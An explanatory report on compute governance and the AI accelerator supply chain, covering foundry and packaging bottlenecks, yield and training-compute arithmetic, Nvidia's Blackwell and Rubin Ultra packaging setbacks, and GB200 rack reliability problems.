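# Compute governance and the AI chip supply chain: how packaging defects and foundry capacity affect frontier training

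## How chips become training systems, and what compute governance is

Compute governance is the use of access to computing power to observe, allocate or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already practise some of it, mostly through export controls, and researchers have proposed much more. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of AI accelerators running together. These are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, most commonly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are also used. A handful of companies make the parts of these chips and one company assembles most of them, so trouble at a single supplier can reach much of the industry within months. This concentration is a commercial problem for developers, but it is also the main reason compute governance appeals to people who want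 some public control over AI.

### The production chain

Nvidia and AMD design AI accelerators to sell, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centres. Broadcom helps Google with its TPU, and firms such as Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with its Trainium, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' reports. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon don't own chip factories, so they order from a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity.

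TSMC prints the circuits on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the individual chips that do the computing (the "logic"). Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use variants of TSMC's 5-nanometre node (N5), while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use its 3-nanometre node (N3). Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs roughly $17,500 for N5 and $20,000 for N3. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes another one to four weeks.

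An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in different factories from the logic die. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the logic die and feed it data quickly, so that the processor spends less time idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in quantity. The amount per accelerator has risen steeply, from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, to 288 gigabytes in the later B300.

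Advanced packaging connects logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A designer who cannot get CoWoS capacity therefore has no easy alternative. Packaging, final assembly and final testing together take about eight weeks.

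In one set of estimates, Epoch AI places fabrication of the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. Packaging can't begin without HBM, so the buyer needs it at least 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's fuller methodology gives only 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, because it measures from when the finished wafer leaves the foundry. These are typical durations from public industry sources. TSMC has not confirmed them, and it could presumably speed up an urgent order.

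The lags matter most when chips turn out to be defective. If engineers can fix the fault on the packaging line, these figures suggest good chips are about two months away. If the fix needs a new logic die, the foundry has to make it, and the wait is closer to four months, plus any redesign time.

A shipped accelerator still cannot train a large model alone. Nvidia's H100 servers hold eight GPUs each, and its newer NVL72 rack joins 72 GPU packages with links so fast that they act almost as one machine. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. Patel and Nishball (2024) explain in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split each layer across several chips. Those chips must swap partial results several times per layer, and only the fastest links can keep up. Other ways of dividing the work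 can run over slower connections, so developers use them between servers and between buildings, where switches from Nvidia or Broadcom and large numbers of optical transceivers carry the data.

The last stage is the data centre. Patel and Nishball estimated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need more than $4 billion of servers and about 150 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. Each GPU draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU. When they wrote, in June 2024, no single building had room for a new load of that size, so a cluster usually spanned several buildings on a campus. Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Oracle and xAI were building sites on this scale. xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis because it lacked a better site.

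### Yield and the scarcest input

Yield is the share of dies or packages that work after manufacture. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85% for logic dies at advanced nodes. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a flaw. Packaging yields are much higher. CoWoS-S, the older form of CoWoS, yields 95 to 99%, although the newer CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, started lower.

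The two kinds of failure have very different costs. A bad die wastes a small patch of a wafer. A bad package wastes a die that had already passed its tests, along with all the HBM attached to it, and HBM is the most expensive component. So the number of wafers a designer must buy depends on both yields. For a package with one logic die, Epoch AI's formula is:

logic wafers = finished chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

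The formulas for memory and for packaging wafers also divide by packaging yield. Poor packaging yield therefore reduces output whichever input is scarce, while poor die yield reduces it only when logic is scarce.

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The input that supports the fewest accelerators therefore limits total output and is the binding constraint.

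To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month a designer has enough good logic dies for 420,000 packages, enough HBM for 300,000, and enough CoWoS capacity for 192,000, with a packaging yield of 95%.

| Change | Packages started | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 192,000 | 182,400 |
| HBM supply doubles | 192,000 | 182,400 |
| Packaging capacity doubles | 300,000 | 285,000 |
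| Packaging yield falls to 80% | 192,000 | 153,600 |

Doubling the memory does not raise output, while doubling the packaging capacity raises it by just over half, because memory then becomes the limit. The fall in yield cuts output by 28,800 chips a month, even though no supplier delivers less.

Actual supply is a little more flexible than the rule suggests. Designers hold stocks, so a shortage can stay hidden for a while. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI guesses that HBM made up about half of the portion for data-centre GPUs. Designers can also change their product mix so that each product uses less memory. Of the three inputs, advanced logic wafers are the easiest to get more of, because phones and PCs use them too and an AI company can outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS already go almost entirely to AI, so an AI company that needs more of either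 has to compete mainly with other AI companies.

### From chips to training compute

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication or the like. The sum is simple:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of theoretical peak performance that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The rest is lost to waiting for data, communication between chips, repeated calculations and breakdowns. Patel and Nishball reported that AI laboratories were reaching up to 40% on H100s for very large models, using 16-bit numbers. At that precision, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP over a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds).

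For comparison, their figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. The hypothetical H100 run would use 16 times as much compute. The GPT-4 figure is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI did not publish it. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces SemiAnalysis's account of the run to leaked data and gives the number of chips as 25,000.

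The formula is less exact than it looks. If the same 100,000 chips use 8-bit numbers, their peak doubles to 198 exaFLOP per second, utilisation drops to about 35%, and a hundred-day run performs roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone who knew the exact chip count and run length but not the number format could still be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

Breakdowns reduce a cluster's effective size by lowering its utilisation, and they are frequent in large clusters. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link fails on average once in five years, a new 100,000-GPU cluster has so many links that the first failure would occur after about 26 minutes. Operators keep spare servers switched on to take over when something fails. The chips in those spares count towards the cluster's total but do no training until they are needed.

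Because the four terms multiply, a developer can trade one for another. With 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, the example run takes 125 days instead of 100, so the shortage delays the model but doesn't prevent it. A developer can also take chips from other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, as Transformer reported. The remaining GPUs were answering users' requests or running experiments. Josh You thought that using about half the fleet for three months would be irresponsible. It was possible, though, which is one reason a chip shortage may lead to slower service or fewer experiments rather than a smaller training run.

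Training runs may also be smaller than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The H100 cluster in the example would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The size of the largest clusters is therefore a poor guide to what one frontier model requires. McCandlish still called compute an important basis of AI research, which makes sense because a final training run comes after many trial runs.

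### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states the case most fully. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes. They begin with the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. They give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, however, is a physical object in one place, and while one person uses its capacity nobody else can.

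From this they draw four properties of compute. It is *detectable*, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in industrial buildings with conspicuous power and cooling needs. Their example is an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts. It is *excludable*, because a user must own the chips or rent them, and the owner can refuse. It is *quantifiable*, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. At the time they wrote, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. They add that supply is inelastic, meaning output cannot rise quickly when demand does.

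I would rank excludability and concentration as the sturdier pair.

The paper acknowledges that detection has gaps. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are doing. The number of chips gives only a rough indication of training compute, which also depends on factors such as the number format used. There is less doubt about ownership and the short list of suppliers.

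Sastry and colleagues name three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI; cloud companies could report very large training jobs, for instance. Allocation means changing who has computing power and for what, through subsidies, denial of access or changes to the total supply. Enforcement means responding to broken rules through ordinary penalties or, more ambitiously, through chips that block certain work. Sastry and colleagues call hardware enforcement highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, would be desirable. They also describe allocation as a blunt tool because it requires knowing beforehand which users will do harm.

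Much of the later criticism concerns the link between compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance so far as the governance of training, with legal duties based on the FLOP used to build a model. Developers can now get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, so the training figure reflects only part of what the system can do. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to legal thresholds than to chip supply, because a shortage of accelerators limits long reasoning as well as training.

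The harder problem is that a finished model needs few chips, so control through hardware is far easier before a dangerous model exists than after. Barnett (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. Better algorithms also weaken this control. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, which means a tenfold fall takes between about seven months and about two years. That range is too wide to predict timing well, but even at the slowest rate, any fixed limit on training compute would need frequent revision.

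Barnett is more hopeful about the supply chain itself. So few plants make AI chips that tracking new chips looks considerably easier than finding those already sold. Barnett also argues that slowing AI or steering it towards safer methods would take largely the same monitoring equipment and institutions as stopping it. If so, the supply chain matters even to governments that do not want to stop AI.

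Deliberately slowing AI is no longer only a theoretical idea. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, treats limits on inputs such as compute as the most representative proposal for pacing American laboratories. Sastry and colleagues had already suggested that compute is perhaps the easiest input to adjust in a way others can verify. They also noted that a simple limit on chip production could slow AI, but would raise chip prices and not let a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

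Since 2023, defects and shortages not caused by policy have interrupted the chain at several points. They provide a rough natural experiment on a question the theory leaves open, which is whether governments could use the supply chain to slow or steer training deliberately. One important difference is that when a package fails or memory runs short, the designer, the foundry and the customers all work to fix the problem, and they have billions of dollars to spend on it. A government that imposed the same shortage would have to maintain it against that effort, while the chips already in data centres kept working.

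## Packaging defects in Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin Ultra

Nvidia has had two serious setbacks with advanced packaging since 2023. In 2024 a design flaw delayed its Blackwell GPUs by about three months, and in 2026 it reportedly dropped the largest version of Rubin Ultra, a GPU planned for 2027. Analysts and trade reporters linked both setbacks to CoWoS-L, the newer form of CoWoS. Nvidia has admitted the Blackwell flaw but has said almost nothing about Rubin Ultra, so the account of Rubin Ultra relies on SemiAnalysis and on press reports that partly contradict one another.

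### Why one package holds several dies

A foundry prints each layer of a chip by projecting light through a patterned mask, or reticle, onto one patch of the wafer at a time. The largest patch that current machines can expose at once, known as the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package*. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to print several dies and wire them together.

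Nvidia's Blackwell B200 combines two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight stacks of HBM in one package, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a GPU from a Supermicro server. The dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second.

Nvidia's earlier accelerators used CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single thin slab of silicon. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) explain why TSMC could not keep enlarging the slab. Silicon is brittle, so a thin slab gets harder to handle as its area increases. The slab is also printed in the same way as a chip, so a large one needs several exposures stitched together, which raises its cost. They put the practical maximum at about 3.5 times the reticle limit, which TSMC had already reached with AMD's MI300.

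The available area is roughly 3,000 square millimetres. Two dies of the maximum size take up more than half of it before any memory is added, and four would not fit because they would need over 3,400 square millimetres.

CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon slab with an organic layer, a polymer with copper wiring in it. The organic layer isn't brittle, but its wiring is too coarse for the busiest connections, so TSMC embeds small pieces of silicon, called bridge dies, in the layer wherever two neighbouring parts exchange a lot of data. Patel and colleagues consider CoWoS-L much more complex than CoWoS-S but the only way to make bigger packages.

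### How heat bends a package

Most materials expand as they get hotter, but by different amounts. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, and the organic laminates in chip packages by about 15. The package also sits on a substrate, a small, usually organic circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server.

The problem starts in assembly, when the production line heats the stack until thousands of tiny solder bumps melt to join the dies to the layer beneath them. As the stack cools, the solder hardens and locks the layers together before most of the shrinking happens. A 50-millimetre length of silicon shrinks by 0.03 millimetres when it cools by 200 degrees, while the same length of laminate would shrink by 0.15 millimetres on its own. Because the solder stops the layers from sliding past each other, the stack bends like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat,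 an effect engineers call warpage.

Hardwareluxx notes that even bending measured in micrometres can keep some dies from making full contact with the substrate. A bump that doesn't reach its pad carries no signal, and a joint that holds at first may crack later because the chip heats and cools whenever its workload changes.

Larger packages warp more because, for a given curvature, the height of the bow grows with the square of the package's length. Doubling the length makes the bow four times as high.

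CoWoS-L adds a complication by combining the two materials in one layer. A silicon bridge hardly shrinks, while the organic material around it shrinks much more. Patel and colleagues describe a mismatch between the dies, bridges, organic interposer and substrate, which all pull on one another. They add that TSMC has to place the bridges very accurately, especially those between the two compute dies, which leaves little room for movement.

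### The Blackwell delay of 2024

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and said it would ship in the second quarter. On 2 August, the technology publication The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported a delay of three months or more. SemiAnalysis published its own account two days later. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* gives the revised dates from that account. The first Blackwell GPUs would slip from the third quarter to the fourth, and the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia processor and goes into the large racks, would slip from the fourth quarter to early 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson said only that production was "on track" to increase in the second half of the year.

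Nvidia gave its first real explanation on 28 August, with its quarterly results. Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) records that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors the company had changed the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yields. Kress expected production to ramp up and bring in several billion dollars in the fourth fiscal quarter, from November to January. Blackwell had in a sense shipped on time, because Kress's written commentary, quoted by Fierce Sensors, mentions deliveries in the second quarter, but these were samples for customers to test.

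Fortune (2024) noted that the new date was still within the second half of the year, though at the very end. Quartz reported that Nvidia's shares were down about 3.7% by the middle of the next day despite record revenue, perhaps because of the delay or because investors had hoped for more in general.

In Denmark on 23 October, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said more bluntly that the chips had worked but a design flaw had made the yield low. "It was 100% Nvidia's fault," he said. He also dismissed talk of tension with TSMC as "fake news" and credited the foundry with helping Nvidia recover, according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Blackwell computers needed seven new chip designs, which all had to enter production at the same time.

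By then the fix was about two months old. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* predicted that the corrected GPUs would enter mass production in late October and start shipping in early 2025. The article says that revising a chip usually takes around three months, including finding the fault, and describes Nvidia and TSMC's repair as quick. These dates also roughly fit Epoch AI's estimate that a fix requiring a new logic die takes four months.

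### Competing accounts of the cause

Nvidia confirmed a design flaw, a low yield and a new mask, but it didn't say which part of the chip or package was at fault. The more detailed explanations come from outside the company.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Design flaw that lowered yield | Huang | Confirmed, October 2024 |
| New GPU mask to raise yield | Kress | Confirmed, August 2024 |
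| Warpage from unequal expansion | Patel and colleagues; Tom's Hardware | Analysis and press report |
| Redesign of the bridge dies | Patel and colleagues | Rumour, by their own description |
| Redesign of the die's top metal layers and bumps | Patel and colleagues; Tom's Hardware | Rumour, but fits the new mask |
| Too little CoWoS-L capacity | Patel and colleagues | Analysts' estimate |

Several of these explanations may be true together. The top metal layers are the last wiring that the foundry prints on a die, and they lead to the bumps that connect it to the interposer. Changing these layers requires new masks for them but leaves the transistors underneath unchanged. That would explain Huang's remark in August, quoted by Quartz, that "there were no functional changes necessary". Changing the layers would also make sense as a response to warpage, since stronger or better-placed contacts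 might survive some bending.

The bridge dies are separate pieces of silicon with their own masks, so a change to the GPU mask is not evidence that anyone redesigned them. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang whether the packaging had also changed. In his recorded answer, Huang discussed the mask and Blackwell's functions but not the packaging. That omission is weak evidence about whether the packaging changed, but it means the bridge redesign remained a rumour.

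Huang's acceptance of all the blame also calls for some caution. Patel and colleagues had attributed the limited supply to both packaging problems at TSMC and Nvidia's design. Huang was in a position to know, but he had good reason not to embarrass a supplier that Nvidia could not replace. The safest conclusion is that the fault lay at least partly in Nvidia's design and that engineers could correct it without changing what the chip does.

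### What the delay cost, and what filled the gap

The only cost Nvidia acknowledged directly was a provision for low-yielding Blackwell material, a charge for stock that had lost value. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows that adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 78.9% to 75.7% in the quarter to July. On revenue of $30.0 billion, the drop equals about $960 million. Kress blamed both the provision and a change in the mix of products sold, so the low-yielding material probably cost less than that.

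Customers' losses are harder to measure. Patel and colleagues expected lower volumes in the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, with a smaller effect on the date of the first deliveries. CoWoS-L capacity was short, so Nvidia was reserving nearly all of it for the GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had in effect cancelled the B100 and B200 versions for ordinary eight-GPU servers after some small early batches.

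This claim may have been too strong. The GPU that TechInsights took apart in early 2025 came from an eight-GPU B200 server of this kind, so at least some reached the market, though one server isn't enough to tell whether many did.

Patel and colleagues described a simpler substitute, the B200A, for customers who could not get the original product. It would have one compute die and four HBM stacks instead of two dies and eight stacks. A package that small fits on a CoWoS-S interposer, and outside packaging companies such as Amkor could also assemble it. Buyers would get less memory for their money, up to 144 gigabytes instead of 192, and less memory bandwidth than the previous-generation H200 offers.

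Hopper, the previous generation, filled most of the gap. Kress said in August that Hopper supply had improved and that shipments would rise in the second half of the fiscal year. Nvidia's accounts suggest they did. In the quarter to 27 October 2024, before the Blackwell ramp, revenue was $35.1 billion, up from $18.1 billion a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for the period. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, with Blackwell in production, Nvidia reported $44.1 billion, up 12% from the previous quarter. These totals combine Hopper, Blackwell, networking and gaming, so they show that the company kept growing but not how many Blackwell GPUs it sold. Kress had also said that demand for Blackwell far exceeded supply, which suggests that most of the missing sales were delayed rather than lost.

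The worst known packaging defect in the industry's leading product coincided with record sales. Nvidia had an older design that TSMC could already make on working packaging lines, and buyers who would take almost anything. A government that tried to slow AI by restricting only the newest packaging process would leave the same alternative open, at least at first, though it would shrink over time because TSMC was converting some of its CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L.

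### The four-die Rubin Ultra

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, keeps the layout of two compute dies and eight memory stacks but uses newer memory. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, was to double both counts, with four dies and 16 stacks in one package and about a terabyte of memory.

Doubling the number of parts in a package makes a defect more likely. Suppose the assembly line has to attach every die and memory stack correctly, and one bad connection ruins the package. If each part succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of packages with 10 parts work (0.99^10). With 20 parts, the share falls to 82%. These numbers are illustrative, since neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the actual yields.

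| Success rate per part | 10 parts (2 dies, 8 stacks) | 20 parts (4 dies, 16 stacks) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |

Each failure of the larger package also wastes twice as much material. At a success rate of 98% per part, about 817 of every 1,000 good dies end up in working products if they are packaged in twos, compared with 668 if they are packaged in fours. The two-die design therefore delivers 22% more computing silicon from the same dies and memory, and about 11% more at a 99% success rate.

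If anything, the example underestimates the larger package's failure rate, because it treats failures as independent. Warpage can lift many contacts at once and gets worse with size, so the actual success rate per part would probably be lower in a four-die package than in a two-die one.

Reports of warpage appeared at the end of March 2026, within weeks of Nvidia showing Rubin Ultra at GTC, its annual conference. Hardwareluxx wrote that the four-die package was deforming and that TSMC did not yet have the problem under control, but stressed that this was speculation and that no outsider knew how serious it was. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* covered a report that Nvidia might return to two dies per package and put the packages side by side on the circuit board.

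On 29 June, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra over "manufacturing execution concerns". The replacement, also called Rubin Ultra, would be half the size and have about half the real-world performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) relayed the claim but warned that it was unofficial. The article added that the likely obstacles were the difficulty of joining four dies of nearly maximum size and the cost of cooling them together with 16 memory stacks.

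Many reports named warpage as the cause, but they disagree on the source of that explanation. Exame's *Nvidia cancela versão mais ambiciosa de próximo chip de IA, diz site* (2026) attributes to SemiAnalysis the explanation that the substrate bent in several directions. 龙's *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* attributes it to another outlet, Global Semi Research. The part of SemiAnalysis's post that both articles reproduce mentions only manufacturing. Warpage is plausible given the physics and the March reports, but it hasn't been established as the cause.

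Several users on X replied to the post that the cancellation had been common knowledge since March, and some accused SemiAnalysis of bias or of betting against Nvidia's shares. They had a point about the timing. SemiAnalysis had dated the product's announcement to GTC 2026, but Nvidia had presented the four-die design a year earlier. The accusation of bias is weaker because, as Exame notes, SemiAnalysis was then forecasting Nvidia data-centre revenue 20% above Wall Street's expectations. Investors seemed unconcerned, and the shares were up 1.66% on the afternoon after the post.

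### How much computing power the change removes

SemiAnalysis and Wccftech disagree about what customers would lose. SemiAnalysis compared one package with another, so half the silicon meant about half the performance. Wccftech reported that Nvidia would replace each four-die package with two two-die packages on the circuit board, keeping total computing power and memory from falling.

Nvidia originally planned to put 144 four-die Rubin Ultra packages in each of its new Kyber racks, for a total of 576 dies. With two-die packages, a rack would need 288 packages to reach the same total. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), published a week after the report that the four-die package had been cancelled, still gives the rack's capacity as 144 packages. If that is correct, each rack would hold half as many dies as originally planned. The article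 also reports that the rack has been delayed to 2028.

With a smaller package, TSMC can still make as many dies as before, and the yield example suggests that more of them would survive packaging. Each die also keeps its four stacks of memory. But buyers lose density, so the same computing power takes more packages, more boards and possibly more racks. More of the data also has to travel outside the package, where links are slower. Tom's Hardware observed that buyers who need extra systems to reach the same number of dies may spend more. The loss to the total supply of AI computing is much smaller than a headline about a chip cut in half suggests.

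### What Nvidia has said since

Nvidia did not comment on the June post. When Tom's Hardware asked in July about the reported rack delay, a representative answered "Our roadmap is intact" and gave no details. The site pointed out that this could mean the original roadmap or one that Nvidia had already revised.

In Tokyo on 15 July, Huang rejected claims that manufacturing problems could delay the next generation of systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that the denial covered Vera Rubin, the standard product that pairs Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processor, but not the reported delay to the Rubin Ultra rack.

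Huang was right about the standard product. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Huang had left by the time Nvidia published those results. Kress, now interim chief executive, called it the fastest product ramp in the company's history and said the roadmap was "on track". By November, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were running Rubin racks, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports. Packages with two large dies and eight memory stacks had given Nvidia serious trouble in 2024, but two years later it could sell them in huge numbers.

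None of these statements confirms how many dies Rubin Ultra will have. The most plausible reading is that Nvidia still plans to sell a product by that name, with two dies per package, and that the four-die version will not appear in 2027.

Nvidia may not have abandoned the larger format for good. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific computing with more than 50,000 of the small processing units it calls CUDA cores, and it expects to deliver the chip in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) lists the standard Rubin at 28,672 cores, or 14,336 per die. With that many cores per die, Rubin HPC would need four dies, although Nvidia has not disclosed the layout.

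TSMC is also working on a successor to CoWoS that builds packages on large rectangular panels, which leave room for more dies and memory. According to 龙's article, mass production is expected between late 2028 and the first half of 2029, too late for Rubin Ultra and probably for Rubin HPC. If Rubin HPC holds four dies in one package, Nvidia and TSMC will most likely have to get the existing process to work at that size.

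## Rack connections in Nvidia's GB200 and Kyber systems

Smaller packages put more traffic on the links between packages. In Nvidia's large racks those links are copper, and they have caused trouble twice. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody had yet managed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, the first rack to join 72 GPUs. In July 2026 it reported that a circuit board had delayed Kyber, the planned 144-GPU rack, to 2028. Nvidia denies the delay.

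### What a scale-up domain does

A large model's layers consist mostly of big tables of numbers called parameters, which the GPUs multiply by the data. GPUs that share a layer have to swap results constantly, so developers try to keep each layer inside one scale-up domain.

A larger group of linked GPUs only helps if the model is large enough to use it. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, give the example of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 128 H100s. They ran four copies of the model on 32 GPUs each. Within a copy, groups of four GPUs shared each layer, and each group passed its results on to the next. An H100 server links eight GPUs, but splitting the layers eight ways would have been less efficient. The model's layers are 12,288 numbers wide, so each GPU's share would have dropped from 3,072 to 1,536, with less arithmetic for each piece of data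 moved.

Sending data outside the domain slows training, though not always by much. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s at 41% utilisation. For a later stage, it lengthened the training texts from 8,192 tokens (word fragments) to 131,072 and had to spread each text over 16 servers. Patel and Nishball note that the extra communication reduced utilisation to 38%.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which puts more strain on the links between GPUs. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens and results travel between GPUs at every such layer, and any GPU may need to exchange data with any other. A model with many experts soon outgrows an eight-GPU domain and has to send some of this traffic over the slower network, while a 72-GPU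 domain can hold many more experts.

### How the NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs

Nvidia calls this rack design Oberon. It holds 18 compute trays with four GPU packages each and nine trays of switch chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Every tray plugs into the backplane, shared wiring made of copper cable cartridges that connects the compute trays to the switch trays. Each Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the rest of the rack through the backplane, twice the H100's rate, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

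Copper is cheap and needs no extra electronics, whereas an optical link needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe the company's policy as copper where possible and optics where necessary. SemiAnalysis had earlier sketched a 576-GPU version of the GB200 system with plug-in optics, but the transceivers made it too expensive to be worth building. But fast electrical signals fade over short distances in copper, so Nvidia has to pack the GPUs tightly together, which makes the rack hot, heavy and awkward to repair.

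### The backplane faults of 2025

On 20 August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that even the most advanced laboratories and cloud companies could not yet do their largest training runs on GB200 racks. All successful frontier training still ran on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. The racks had been due in early 2025 under the schedule revised after the Blackwell delay, so this was a second wait of perhaps half a year, and this time customers already had some of the hardware.

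Patel and Nishball blamed immature software and poor reliability, and singled out the copper backplane. It was still unreliable after an extensive burn-in, a period of heavy use in which operators try to make weak parts fail before real work starts. Operators also complained that the tools for diagnosing its faults were underdeveloped. A training job stalled by a poor connection can look much like one stalled by a bad GPU or switch, so weak tools probably made many small faults slow to find.

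These findings come from analysts and are based partly on information from operators they do not name. Patel and Nishball were also not very worried about the problem. They said the GB200's introduction was only slightly slower than those of earlier generations, and they expected large efficiency gains by the end of the year.

In mid-2025 these GPUs could run smaller jobs, and the cloud company CoreWeave was testing that year how fast GB200 racks could answer users' requests. But the GPUs were not yet adding to the largest training runs, though a chip count would have included them as frontier training capacity. Rules based on chip counts can therefore rely on figures that include training compute months before it is usable.

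### How much downtime the rack can afford

Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack, including networking and storage, at about $3.9 million for a large cloud company, or $54,000 per GPU. An eight-GPU H100 server cost about $250,000 on the same basis, or $31,000 per GPU. A GB200 GPU also draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 watts for an H100. They calculated that a GB200 GPU costs about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, including running costs.

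At its peak, a GB200 GPU performs about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 2 × 10^15, so the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast. The rack keeps its cost advantage as long as it works for more than a certain share of the time:

break-even availability = cost ratio ÷ speed ratio = 1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 64%

Availability here means the share of time the rack spends on useful training. If the H100s never stop, the rack could be idle for almost 11 days in a 30-day month and still match H100s of the same total cost.

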